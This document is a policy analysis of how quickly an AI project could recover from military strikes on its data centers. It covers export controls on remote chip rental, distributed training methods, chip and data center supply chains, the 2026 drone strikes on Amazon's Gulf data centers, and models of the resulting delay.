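For nearly twenty years, American cloud companies operated on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted chips as it controls their shipment. For example, the department could require a license for a Chinese firm to rent a cluster in an overseas data center, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026),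 but it was still moving through Congress at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

The administration then acted without it. On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) released an interim final rule to stop customers from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under an arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP said the rule was meant to block Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely.

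The rule may face a legal challenge. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argued that existing controls did not clearly cover rented compute and that Commerce needed the bill to secure its authority. While the rule stands, a Chinese project bombed by the United States would need the US government's permission to rent the best chips from any company that obeys American law.

Enforcing the rule depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models, but it had not adopted the proposal when the Biden administration ended a year later. In May 2025 the department published guidance on warning signs that a customer might be acting for a restricted company. A customer can still hide behind an intermediary. *U.S.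 tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported on Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips.

Smuggled chips carry less of this risk because no rental provider can cut off access once they are in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia. That much money would buy about as much hardware as ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. Smuggling on this scale could therefore support a useful number of experiments, but it could not replace a very large data center.

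### Why a host might refuse

None of these rules stops an American project from renting in Japan or Portugal, but the data center's owner or the host government might still refuse.

The most obvious reason for a cloud company to refuse the project is fear of being attacked next, since the attacker has just bombed data centers to stop the same work. Amazon's losses in the Gulf show that being a commercial business does not protect a cloud company, though most of Amazon's customers there could move to other regions because nobody was targeting them. A cloud company also has to consider the other tenants in the building, who never agreed to share it with a military target. Ordinary property insurance excludes acts of war, so the owner could lose several billion dollars of chips without compensation.

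A government might also refuse to host the project because it depends on the attacker for chips or investment. In 2024 the United States made the Emirati company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, in return for continued access to Nvidia chips and a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Malaysia has an even larger data center industry built on American chips, and since July 2025 it has required permits to export them. It would have a lot to lose by hosting a Chinese project that the United States had just attacked.

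An attacker might hesitate to bomb a second country for renting computers to the project, especially one with powerful allies. A treaty ally of the bombed state may already be taking part in the war and have little reason to refuse to rent. Some capacity would therefore be available to an American project, and probably to a Chinese one too, but neither could count on getting it quickly or keeping it. The safest rental is one the project arranged before the attack, with its software already installed.

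### What scattered chips can do

A project that ended up with chips at eight sites in four countries could serve customers almost as well as if the chips were all at one site, and it could also run most of its experiments.

Training the largest models this way is harder, because the chips have to exchange results at every step. For a model with two trillion parameters, each exchange is about 4 terabytes. If a step takes 20 seconds, a site would have to send its share at 1.6 terabits per second, 160 times the speed of a 10-gigabit line. A tenant in somebody else's building usually can't do this, but a company with its own fiber can between some of its sites. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers in 2023.

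*DiLoCo* (2023), a paper by Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a way to reduce the traffic, called distributed low-communication training. Each site receives a full copy of the model and its own portion of the data. It trains alone for several hundred steps, then calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites average these changes and apply the average to the shared model, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. Each site then resumes training from the updated model. With eight groups of machines and 500 steps between exchanges, the method produced models about as good as those from ordinary training, with 500 times less communication.

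In the two-trillion-parameter example, 500 steps take 2 hours and 47 minutes. Sending 4 terabytes and receiving 4 back over a 100-gigabit line takes about 11 minutes, so the chips would be idle about 6% of the time. Over a 10-gigabit line, they would be idle nearly 40% of the time. A later version, *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), sends the model in pieces while training continues, which removes much of the waiting. Each site would still need the same amount of memory. The model's 28-terabyte training state would fill the memory of at least 350 H100s before training began, so a few dozen chips in a rented rack would be no use for the main run.

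The DiLoCo paper tested its training method on models of up to 400 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used the method to train INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s on three continents. The chips were busy 83% of the time when the run spanned the world and 96% when it stayed within the United States. The largest well-documented run of this kind by early 2026 was Covenant-72B, in which volunteers used a related method to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. The training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch's 2025 estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

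A bombed company would have much better equipment than these volunteers, with tens of thousands of chips at each site and leased lines between them. So the thousandfold gap reflects who has tried the method in public more than how far it can go. But problems do appear at larger scales, and idle time is only one of them. While the sites train separately, their copies of the model diverge, so the averaged model may learn less from the same amount of computation. Nobody outside the companies knows how large that loss would be for a frontier model.

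China may be preparing to work this way. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data center contractor Introl, describes a research network that has linked computing centers in 40 cities since December 2025 and is claimed to be 98% as efficient as a single data center. That is well above what INTELLECT-1 achieved between continents. A fast network would help, but the figure is hard to judge without knowing what kind of job it refers to.

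### An example with 40% of the chips

A hypothetical project has a million H100-equivalents, half for research and half for customers. It plans to train its next model on 150,000 of the research chips for three months and use the other 350,000 for experiments. An attack leaves it with 200,000 chips, and it rents another 200,000 abroad.

If the company keeps the even split, research gets 200,000 chips, or 40% of what it had. If it turns away every customer, research gets all 400,000, or 80%. A company that needs some income might keep 100,000 for customers, a fifth of what they had before, and give research 300,000.

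If the project chooses the last option and its surviving chips are all on one campus, it can train the new model there on 150,000 chips, as planned. That leaves 150,000 for experiments, 43% of the earlier number. The next model would arrive on time, but having fewer chips for experiments would hurt the model after it.

If the surviving computers are scattered instead, the project has to train across several sites. At 85% efficiency, the run takes three and a half months rather than three. At 50%, which is possible for a team trying the method at this scale for the first time, it takes six months.

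The rented chips would cost $4.6 billion a year at $2.60 per chip per hour, which is the 2024 market rate for an H100 plus the 30% rise of 2026. At the price Anthropic agreed for Colossus, they could cost up to twice as much. If the project takes three months to find these chips, it will have 200,000 chips in the meantime. The training run will use 150,000 of those, leaving only 50,000 for all its customers and experiments.

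## How long does it take to replace chips and data centers?

A project that can't rent enough computers has to buy chips and find a building with enough power to run them. It would probably get the chips first, because manufacturers now make so many of them.

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, including about 4 million in each of the last two quarters, according to Epoch AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is weak and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

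At 2.5-fold growth, sales would have reached about 8 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That figure is plausible because Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists shipments of 2 million for Google's TPUs in that quarter, and Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

At that rate, the chips at Colossus 2 equal 17 days of world output. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest campuses together held about 4.9 million H100-equivalents in late November, or eight weeks of output. No project could buy all of that output, and one that got a tenth of it would need five and a half months to replace the chips at Colossus 2, or about four and a half months if output kept growing at the same pace.

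New chips outweigh old losses even faster than that suggests. The world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, so manufacturers sold 1.6 times as much compute in those twelve months as in all earlier years combined.

### How a chip is made

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, whichever company designed them. It first makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that this work starts about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. About eight weeks before shipment, packaging joins the die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind of memory that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. TSMC's packaging method, called CoWoS, places the die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

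The customer then has to install the chips. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get delivered hardware working and earning money, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. If a factory started making a bombed project's replacement chips the day after the attack, they would therefore be running about five months later at the earliest.

Redirecting chips already on the production line is much faster. Output is 8 million H100-equivalents a quarter and production takes 16 weeks, so about 10 million are in production at any time, and some are days from shipping.

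AI chips all have buyers already, and manufacturers can't quickly make more. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones. A government could in principle persuade TSMC to make more AI dies and fewer phone dies, but the extra AI dies would be useless without additional packaging and memory.

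Packaging has since become less of a constraint. TSMC's capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and Epoch AI found that the four designers' share of it fell to between 80% and 85%. Memory then became the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) quotes a Micron executive who in December 2025 called the shortage the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in their 25 years in the industry. So in the first year after a strike, most of the project's replacement chips would have to come from other customers' orders.

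### Who would get chips first

The largest AI companies reserve chips years ahead. Anthropic has arranged to use about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Broadcom, which supplies those chips, is working with two investment firms to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

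An attack on a data center wouldn't cancel existing chip contracts. Anthropic would keep its place in line, but it would want its chips sooner, and the customers ahead of it would want to be paid for waiting. Google could replace lost chips faster, because it designs its own and could send the next delivery to DeepMind instead of to its cloud customers.

If the buyers couldn't agree, the American government could decide for them. In 2020 it used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers priority for supplies. The act doesn't bind TSMC in Taiwan or SK Hynix in South Korea, but the government would only need to tell Nvidia and Broadcom, which are American companies, where to send the chips they had already ordered. Other AI projects would be among the customers whose chips were diverted. They might support such an order after an attack on their country, but they would be unlikely to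 accept it for years.

A Chinese project couldn't count on any of this. American export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so its AI chips come from a separate supply chain. Those chips made up only about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines, which China struggles to make. Smuggling would help, but slowly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median works out to about 17,000 a month over the 39 months since the controls began. At that rate, even a project that received every smuggled chip would need about six months to collect 100,000 H100-equivalents.

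### If a chip factory is lost too

A strike on a data center leaves the chip factories, or fabs, untouched, but a war over Taiwan might damage them. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips, and most of its fabs are in Taiwan.

A new chip factory, or fab, takes years to build. TSMC began building its first large fab in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. It builds faster in Taiwan, where it has experienced contractors, but even there a fab usually takes about two years. An advanced fab also needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, at a rate of a few dozen a year. If several fabs were destroyed at the same time, their replacements would have to share that supply with every other fab under construction.

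Partial damage is much quicker to repair. In March 2021 a fire burned a small part of a clean room at a Renesas chip plant in Naka, Japan. The plant restarted production in four weeks and was back at full capacity in a little over three months. Other Japanese companies sent engineers, and equipment makers gave the plant priority. They could hardly do that for a dozen plants at once.

Packaging plants appear to be easier to replace than fabs, judging by how fast TSMC expanded its own. But losing any of these factories would hurt every project that buys from TSMC, so the bombed project wouldn't necessarily fall further behind its competitors. All of them would have to make do with existing chips.

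### From empty land to a working cluster

Data centers take longer to replace than chips. A developer has to buy land, arrange a power supply, get permits and order equipment with long delivery times. Contractors put up the shell, then install the electrical equipment, cooling and pipework. Engineers test all of it before anyone switches on the chips.

Building a data center can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026). All three work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction through satellite images and local filings. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The two figures are compatible because a company may own land for years before clearing it, and the companies behind the largest sites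 order much of their equipment before construction begins.

The waits in this table come mainly from Knuhtsen and colleagues. The last column is an assessment of what might survive an attack.

| Stage | Wait for a new site in 2026 | What a bombed site might still have |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Months to years | The land, and permits if the design stays the same |
| Grid connection | 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas | The power line and the right to use it |
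| Transformers and switchgear | Usually over a year; 3 to 5 years for one transformer part | Undamaged units |
| Gas turbines | Several years | Undamaged units and the gas pipeline |
| Building shell | Months | Foundations and undamaged halls |
| Cooling, wiring and testing | Often longer than the shell | Whatever is in undamaged halls |
| Installing servers | Weeks to three months | Few servers, if fire or water reached them |

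Estimates of the wait for grid power vary. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter, gives four to seven years in many of the main AI markets, up from two or three in 2024. The wait is so long because grid operators have many requests to review. By April 2026, the Texas operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, almost five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considers about 311 gigawatts of this to be "phantom" demand from data centers that will probably never be built, but the operator still has to review those requests.

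Many companies now generate their own power instead of waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus built for OpenAI, which starts on gas generators at the site and connects to the grid later to expand. But generators have waiting lists too. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main lines of power equipment three to four years ahead. New factories won't help soon. Hitachi's plant in South Boston, Virginia, for example, was announced in September 2025 and should open in 2028.

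Skilled labor is also scarce. Companies building at Abilene pay inflated wages and house workers on site. Some now order factory-built sections so that they need fewer electricians and pipefitters there.

### Fast builds and ordinary ones

The best-known example of a data center built quickly is Colossus 1 in Memphis. xAI finished it in 122 days in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2*, which quotes SemiAnalysis. xAI converted an existing industrial building, so the 122 days don't include constructing one.

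xAI reached 200 megawatts at Colossus 2 in six months. Comparable clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Bisnow also reported that a full gigawatt might be possible three months later. The site did not overtake Amazon's 1,037-megawatt campus in Indiana until the autumn of 2026, about a year later.

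Less experienced builders face more delays. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site to the cloud company Nebius in four months. It used prefabricated parts and put up the shell very fast, but suppliers then delivered late, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer. In September an executive wrote that delivery was imminent, but satellite images from mid-December showed that half the building still lacked chillers. SemiAnalysis estimates that DataOne finished in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months, and still considers this very fast for the industry.

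Switching to newer chips can also cause delays. Core Scientific planned to deliver 250 megawatts to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, some of it at a site in Denton, Texas, but fell behind. It blamed part of the delay on redesigning the infrastructure for Nvidia's newer GB200 system. Permits and bad weather also slowed the work, and SemiAnalysis suspects that an exploding transformer did too. A company rebuilding after a strike would face the same redesign if it wanted the latest chips, since a data hall designed for one generation may not be able to cool the next.

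For some sites the obstacles are mostly legal. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned a campus in New Mexico that would make all its own power from gas. Their applications for two sets of turbines drew about 7,155 public comments, and regulators doubted that the turbines could stay under the emission limits. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas. The gas pipeline was then delayed because New Mexico refused to let it cross state land and federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029 instead of 2027.

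### What a bombed site could reuse

An owner rebuilding in the same place would avoid most of the New Mexico problems. The gas pipeline would probably survive because it runs underground, and the owner would probably keep the right to draw power from the grid. If local rules required new permits, a government that considered the project vital could waive many of them. The 7-to-10-year wait for a grid connection would then apply only if the project moved to a new site.

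The equipment between the power line and the chips is harder to replace. Large transformers stand outdoors next to the data halls, and an attack might well destroy them. Most of the wait for a new transformer is time in a queue, so an owner who can skip the queue could get one fairly soon. Buyers normally reserve a place by paying a deposit, and 10% to 15% is now standard for on-site power systems. Microsoft or Amazon could use a transformer meant for one of its unfinished sites. American utilities also keep a shared stock of large spares for emergencies, though these might not fit. Chinese manufacturers have been supplying electrical equipment to American data centers, but they might not be allowed to help if China had carried out the attack.

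Developers can also finish data centers sooner by spending more. The data center developer QTS paid $55.1 million to speed up one project by four months, according to a federal filing that Ambition Capital cites. Paying ten times as much for the same speedup would still make sense for a campus worth tens of billions of dollars.

Moving into a data center already under construction may be faster than rebuilding on the old site. In mid-2026 the two largest cloud builders alone had more than 5 gigawatts of data centers under construction in the United States, about four times the power of Colossus 2. A bombed project could install its replacement chips in the next of these halls to be finished, though this would delay whatever the owner had planned for that hall.

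These cases suggest a rough range of rebuilding times. Once it has the chips, a project with access to a nearly finished hall could be running again in a few weeks to three months. Rebuilding a large site that still has its power connection might take 6 to 15 months, based on Colossus 2 and its slower competitors. A new site with a new grid connection would take from under two years to more than four, and an underground site would take even longer. These are peacetime figures, and builders would work more slowly if they expected another attack.

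A rebuilt site might also have more compute than the old one. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year, and power usually limits how many chips a site can run. Amazon's Indiana campus has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Colossus 2 has about 1,180. If Amazon refilled the same power capacity with chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the campus would have about 50% more compute.

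### Paying for a second data center

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works. (The figure is about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling.) Actual costs vary with local wages and the price a company negotiates for its chips. At these rates, a campus the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion to build from scratch. If the building and its power supply survived intact but the machines didn't, the owner would still have to pay $32 billion, so the main benefit of reusing the site would be the time saved.

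A second Colossus 2 would cost $47 billion, and companies already spend on this scale. Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, so the replacement would take about 5% of a year's spending. A government could also afford it, since the cost is about 5% of what the United States spends on defense each year.

A private company would probably have to borrow to rebuild. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they have little cash left over for a disaster. Lenders have been willing so far. Also in June, Broadcom closed a $35 billion financing round with Apollo and Blackstone for a one-gigawatt Anthropic deployment. In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that a lack of money was unlikely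 to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

After a strike, though, lending would be riskier. The borrower would still owe money for the destroyed chips, which might have been the loan's collateral. Lenders would also want to know what would prevent another attack. If a cloud company owned the site, its tenant might be entitled to stop paying rent just when the company needed the income to rebuild.

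Insurance would cover little of this. Specialist insurers sell coverage for war damage, but they probably wouldn't insure a $47 billion campus that a foreign state had already bombed. The federal program that has backed terrorism insurance since 2002 doesn't pay for property destroyed in a war declared by Congress.

The government could provide the missing insurance, as it did in the Second World War. After Pearl Harbor, Congress funded the War Damage Corporation, which worked through private insurers to sell homeowners and businesses coverage against enemy attack. A similar scheme for data centers would be much easier to set up before an attack than after one. It would let banks lend again, with taxpayers carrying the risk of a second strike.

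### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Iran's 2026 attack on Amazon sites is the only known case of a large American cloud company's data centers being hit in war. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* describes it as probably the first publicly confirmed case.

On February 28, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf states. Its drones hit the two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates early on March 1 and damaged the one in Bahrain soon after. Amazon at first reported only that "objects" had struck its equipment. It confirmed the drone strikes almost 36 hours after first reporting trouble, according to The Stack. More attacks hit Amazon's Gulf sites later in the war.

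Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon warned within days of the strikes that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage.

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, each with several "availability zones". A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, far enough from other zones that a fire or power cut in one shouldn't affect another. Customers who want protection run their software in two or three zones at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the drones knocked out two of the Emirati region's three zones. This defeated the usual precaution, which was designed for accidents that strike one zone at a time. Three large banks in the Emirates reported outages, and Careem, which millions of residents use for rides and food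 deliveries, went down.

Amazon told customers to restore their systems from backups elsewhere and send their traffic to regions in Europe, Asia or the United States. Those with recent copies outside the Gulf could start immediately. Others had no good option, because local law required banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep some data inside the country. Christian writes that they had to put up with the long outage. Amazon would not comment beyond its status page, so it is hard to tell how quickly the others moved, though most had moved by September.

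Repairs went more slowly than Amazon expected. On April 30 it announced that neither region could yet support customers' applications and that repairs would take several more months. It had suspended billing in both regions. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) estimated that full recovery would take nearly half a year. But six months after the first strikes, Amazon still couldn't restart several sites, and it doesn't appear to have announced a full recovery since.

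South Korea recovered faster from the Daejeon fire, restoring more than 90% of its government services within five weeks. Daejeon was at peace, and nobody was likely to attack the repair crews. In the Gulf, Amazon had to decide whether to install new machines in places that Iran had attacked more than once. Amazon also had less reason to rush than an AI project that had lost its main cluster.

Other differences make the case look too favorable. Drones do less structural damage than heavy bombs, which can bring down a whole hall and leave nothing to repair. These were also ordinary commercial sites whose customers ran thousands of separate programs on mostly standard servers, and Amazon had room for many of them in other regions. A large training run needs tens of thousands of scarce chips on one fast network, and no cloud company keeps that many idle. However, an AI project could train its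 model in almost any country with the chips and the power, while an Emirati bank has to keep its records at home.

We therefore can't estimate from the Gulf strikes how many months a bombed training cluster would take to rebuild. But the strikes show that a few drones can put a modern data center out of action for more than half a year when its owner isn't desperate to reopen it. An owner's first estimate after an attack would probably be too short, since Amazon's forecast in April was too optimistic, as DataOne's had been in New Jersey even without a war.

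## How much delay follows from a given loss of computing power?

The delay from losing chips depends mostly on how many new ones arrive afterward. Suppose a project has C chips on the day of the strike and its compute doubles every T months. Without the strike, it would have C × 2^(t/T) chips t months later. The strike destroys a share f of the C chips. The examples here use a doubling time of nine months, which is roughly how long world sales of AI compute have been taking to double.

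### If deliveries continue on schedule

Suppose that every chip the project had on order still arrives on its original date. The project is then always short by the same number of chips, f × C, however large it grows, and after t months it has C × (2^(t/T) − f). To find how far behind it is, look for the earlier date on which it would have had that many chips without the strike. If that date is L months earlier, then

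2^((t − L)/T) = 2^(t/T) − f

Dividing both sides by 2^(t/T) and taking logarithms to base 2, which count doublings, gives

L = −T × log₂(1 − f × 2^(−t/T))

With T = 9 and f = 0.9, the project has as many chips on the day after the strike as it had 30 months earlier. Nine months after the strike it is 8 months behind, after eighteen months it is 3 months behind, and after three years it is about three weeks behind.

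The 30-month figure overstates the setback because it compares the project with its own past and leaves out the large number of new chips about to arrive. For most purposes, it matters more when the project reaches levels of compute it has never had. The project returns to its old size after about 8 months, then reaches twice that size 5 months late and four times that size less than 3 months late. It reaches m times its old compute T × log₂(1 + f/m) months late, where T is the doubling time in months and f is the fraction of compute destroyed. Even if the strike destroyed every chip, the project would reach each new level at most nine months late, because in one doubling time it would receive as many chips as it had owned on the day of the strike.

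This calculation assumes that the strike doesn't affect future deliveries and that the project has buildings and power for them. Both assumptions understate the delay. The calculation also assumes that the project doesn't try to make up the loss, for example by renting computers or buying an earlier place in the delivery queue, and this overstates the delay.

### If deliveries stop or shrink

At the other extreme, the strike could reduce future deliveries by the same proportion as the chips in use. This might happen to a company that pays for new chips with the money customers pay to use the old ones. Its compute would then restart from the surviving share and grow at the old rate, to C × (1 − f) × 2^(t/T). The lag is

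L = T × log₂(1/(1 − f))

and it never shrinks, because t has dropped out of the formula. Losing 90% of the chips leaves the project 30 months behind for good. Losing half leaves it 9 months behind, and losing a quarter a little under 4.

A real project would probably fall in between. Suppose it loses 90% of its chips and then receives no new ones for a year. Its compute stays flat while the compute in the original plan keeps growing, so the lag grows from 30 months to 42. If suppliers then pick up the old plan where it stopped, the project runs a year later than it would have with on-time deliveries, and its lag falls toward 12 months but never below that. If suppliers instead deliver whatever the original plan had for month 13 onward, the project has missed only one year's chips, and later deliveries soon far exceed those.

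| Deliveries after a 90% loss | Lag after 18 months | Lag after 36 months | Delay in reaching four times the old compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on schedule | 3 months | Under 1 month | 3 months |
| Stop for a year, then rejoin the original calendar | 12 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| Stop for a year, then resume where they left off | 23 months | 14 months | 15 months |
| Shrink by 90% for good | 30 months | 30 months | 30 months |

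An American project bombed in peacetime would probably be near the top of this table for chips, since its contracts and the chip factories would survive. A lack of buildings is more likely to delay it. If the chips arrive on time but sit in a warehouse for a year because no powered hall is ready, the project is in the second row.

All of these figures are proportional to the doubling time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how countries could verify a pause in AI development, assumes that compute doubles every six months, which would cut each figure by a third. Slower growth would raise them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projects that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute will add a year to the wait between deciding to expand and having the chips. With a nine-month doubling time, that extra year would lengthen tenfold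 growth from 30 months to 42 and raise every figure in the table's last row by 40%.

Because chips have long lead times, a bombed project will already have ordered most of what it was going to receive in the next year or two, which makes "deliveries on schedule" more realistic. But it will have to wait longer for any extra chips it orders to replace the lost ones.

### Counting all the computing done so far

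One measure of a project's progress is the number of chips it has running on a given day. Another is the total computing it has done since it began. The total matters because research builds on the results of earlier experiments, and a strike doesn't undo those if the records survive.

Adding up the exponential growth gives a total, without a strike, of C × (T/ln 2) × 2^(t/T) chip-months by month t, where ln 2 is about 0.693 and a chip-month is one chip running for one month. On the day of the strike this comes to 13 chip-months for every chip the project has. If deliveries then continue on schedule, the project misses f × C chip-months every month, or f × C × t in all. Looking for the matching earlier date, as before, gives

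L = −T × log₂(1 − f × x × e^(−x)), where x = t × ln 2/T

The missing computation grows steadily while the total grows exponentially, so the lag rises for a while and then falls. The term x × e^(−x) is largest when x = 1, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.37. The peak therefore comes T/ln 2 months after the strike, which is month 13 in this example, and its height is

L = −T × log₂(1 − f/e)

For a 90% loss the peak is about 5 months. If the strike destroyed every chip, it would be just under 6.

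This measure probably understates the delay. It treats every chip-month as equally useful, but a project with a tenth of its chips can't run its largest experiments for the first few months, however many small ones it runs. It also assumes that the records and trained models survive. The result depends heavily on the new chips arriving. If they don't, and growth restarts from the surviving tenth, then nine months after the loss the lag is about 8 months. After three years it is 24 months, and it keeps rising toward 30.

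### From chips to progress

Research slows by less than the share of chips lost, because researchers drop their least promising experiments first. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a project needs four times the research compute to work twice as fast. By that rule, a project left with a quarter of its chips works at half speed, and one left with a tenth works at about a third. If chip deliveries continue on schedule after a 90% loss, the project's accumulated research falls less than 4 months behind, and the gap is largest about 16 months after the strike.

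Researchers can also redo lost work faster than they did it the first time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that has the same compute as a paused leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, because it now has more chips than the leader had when doing the same work.

Better algorithms shorten the delay too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies the value of a given amount of training compute by about 3.5 each year. A chip stock that doubles every nine months grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows almost ninefold a year and tenfold in about 13 months. A project that loses 90% of its chips therefore falls back to the effective compute it had about 13 months earlier. Counting chips alone, the setback would be 30 months, but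 the project keeps the algorithmic improvements it has made. If deliveries continue on schedule, it regains its old effective compute in about 5 months.

The 13-month figure agrees fairly well with a rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, or half to one generation of models (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation). The rule describes a lasting gap between two countries, so it applies better to a project that can't replace its chips than to one that can.

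Progress could become much faster if AI took over AI research entirely. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of a millionfold increase in effective compute during the first year after full automation, if people try to go as fast as possible. At that rate a tenfold increase takes two months, so losing 90% of the chips would delay the project by only two months if research continued at the same speed. But the automated researchers would have been running on those chips. If the project couldn't replace them and research slowed to a third of its speed, it would need more than three years to reach the level it would otherwise have reached in one. Faster software progress can therefore shorten or lengthen the delay, depending on how much of that progress comes from AI running on the lost chips.

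### A simulation of strikes on the United States and China

A simulation published in 2026 combines these elements to estimate how much an attack would delay the leading project in each country. The project's target is the effective compute needed to train an AI of a given ability, such as a superintelligence or an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. The simulation calculates when the project would reach that target with and without an attack, and the delay is the difference between the two dates.

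The simulation takes the growth of the world's compute from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a study of chip production and use written for the AI 2027 scenario. Epoch AI's data show how each country's compute is divided among sites but contain little about China's share of the world total. For that share, the simulation uses Zakaria and Corvino's estimates of supply and demand, which give about 14%. It lowers the share to 9% by the date of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will by then have partly shut off imports, smuggling and remote rental.

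The estimates of software progress come from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how earlier models of this type work. They calculate how much research gets done from the share of research tasks that AI can do, the compute available for experiments and the compute available for running AI workers. They then convert that research into gains in software efficiency, using an equation from growth economics in which new ideas become harder to find over time. Multiplying those gains by the training compute gives effective compute. In such a model, a strike therefore reduces effective compute both because the project has fewer chips for training and because it discovers fewer software improvements.

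The simulation has three levels of attack. A minimal attack hits either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain, and a medium attack hits both. In a maximal attack, the attacker destroys 90% of the country's compute and then, each month indefinitely, 90% of whatever the country adds.

In the simulation, destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's compute, and nothing else, barely changes the date at which it reaches the target, because each year adds more compute than the year before. An attack on the supply chain alone produces a peak delay nearly ten times as long. The simulation's author expects that losing the leading chip and packaging plants would remove more than 90% of future compute for years. That is plausible, since a chip plant typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A leading company could still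 keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips.

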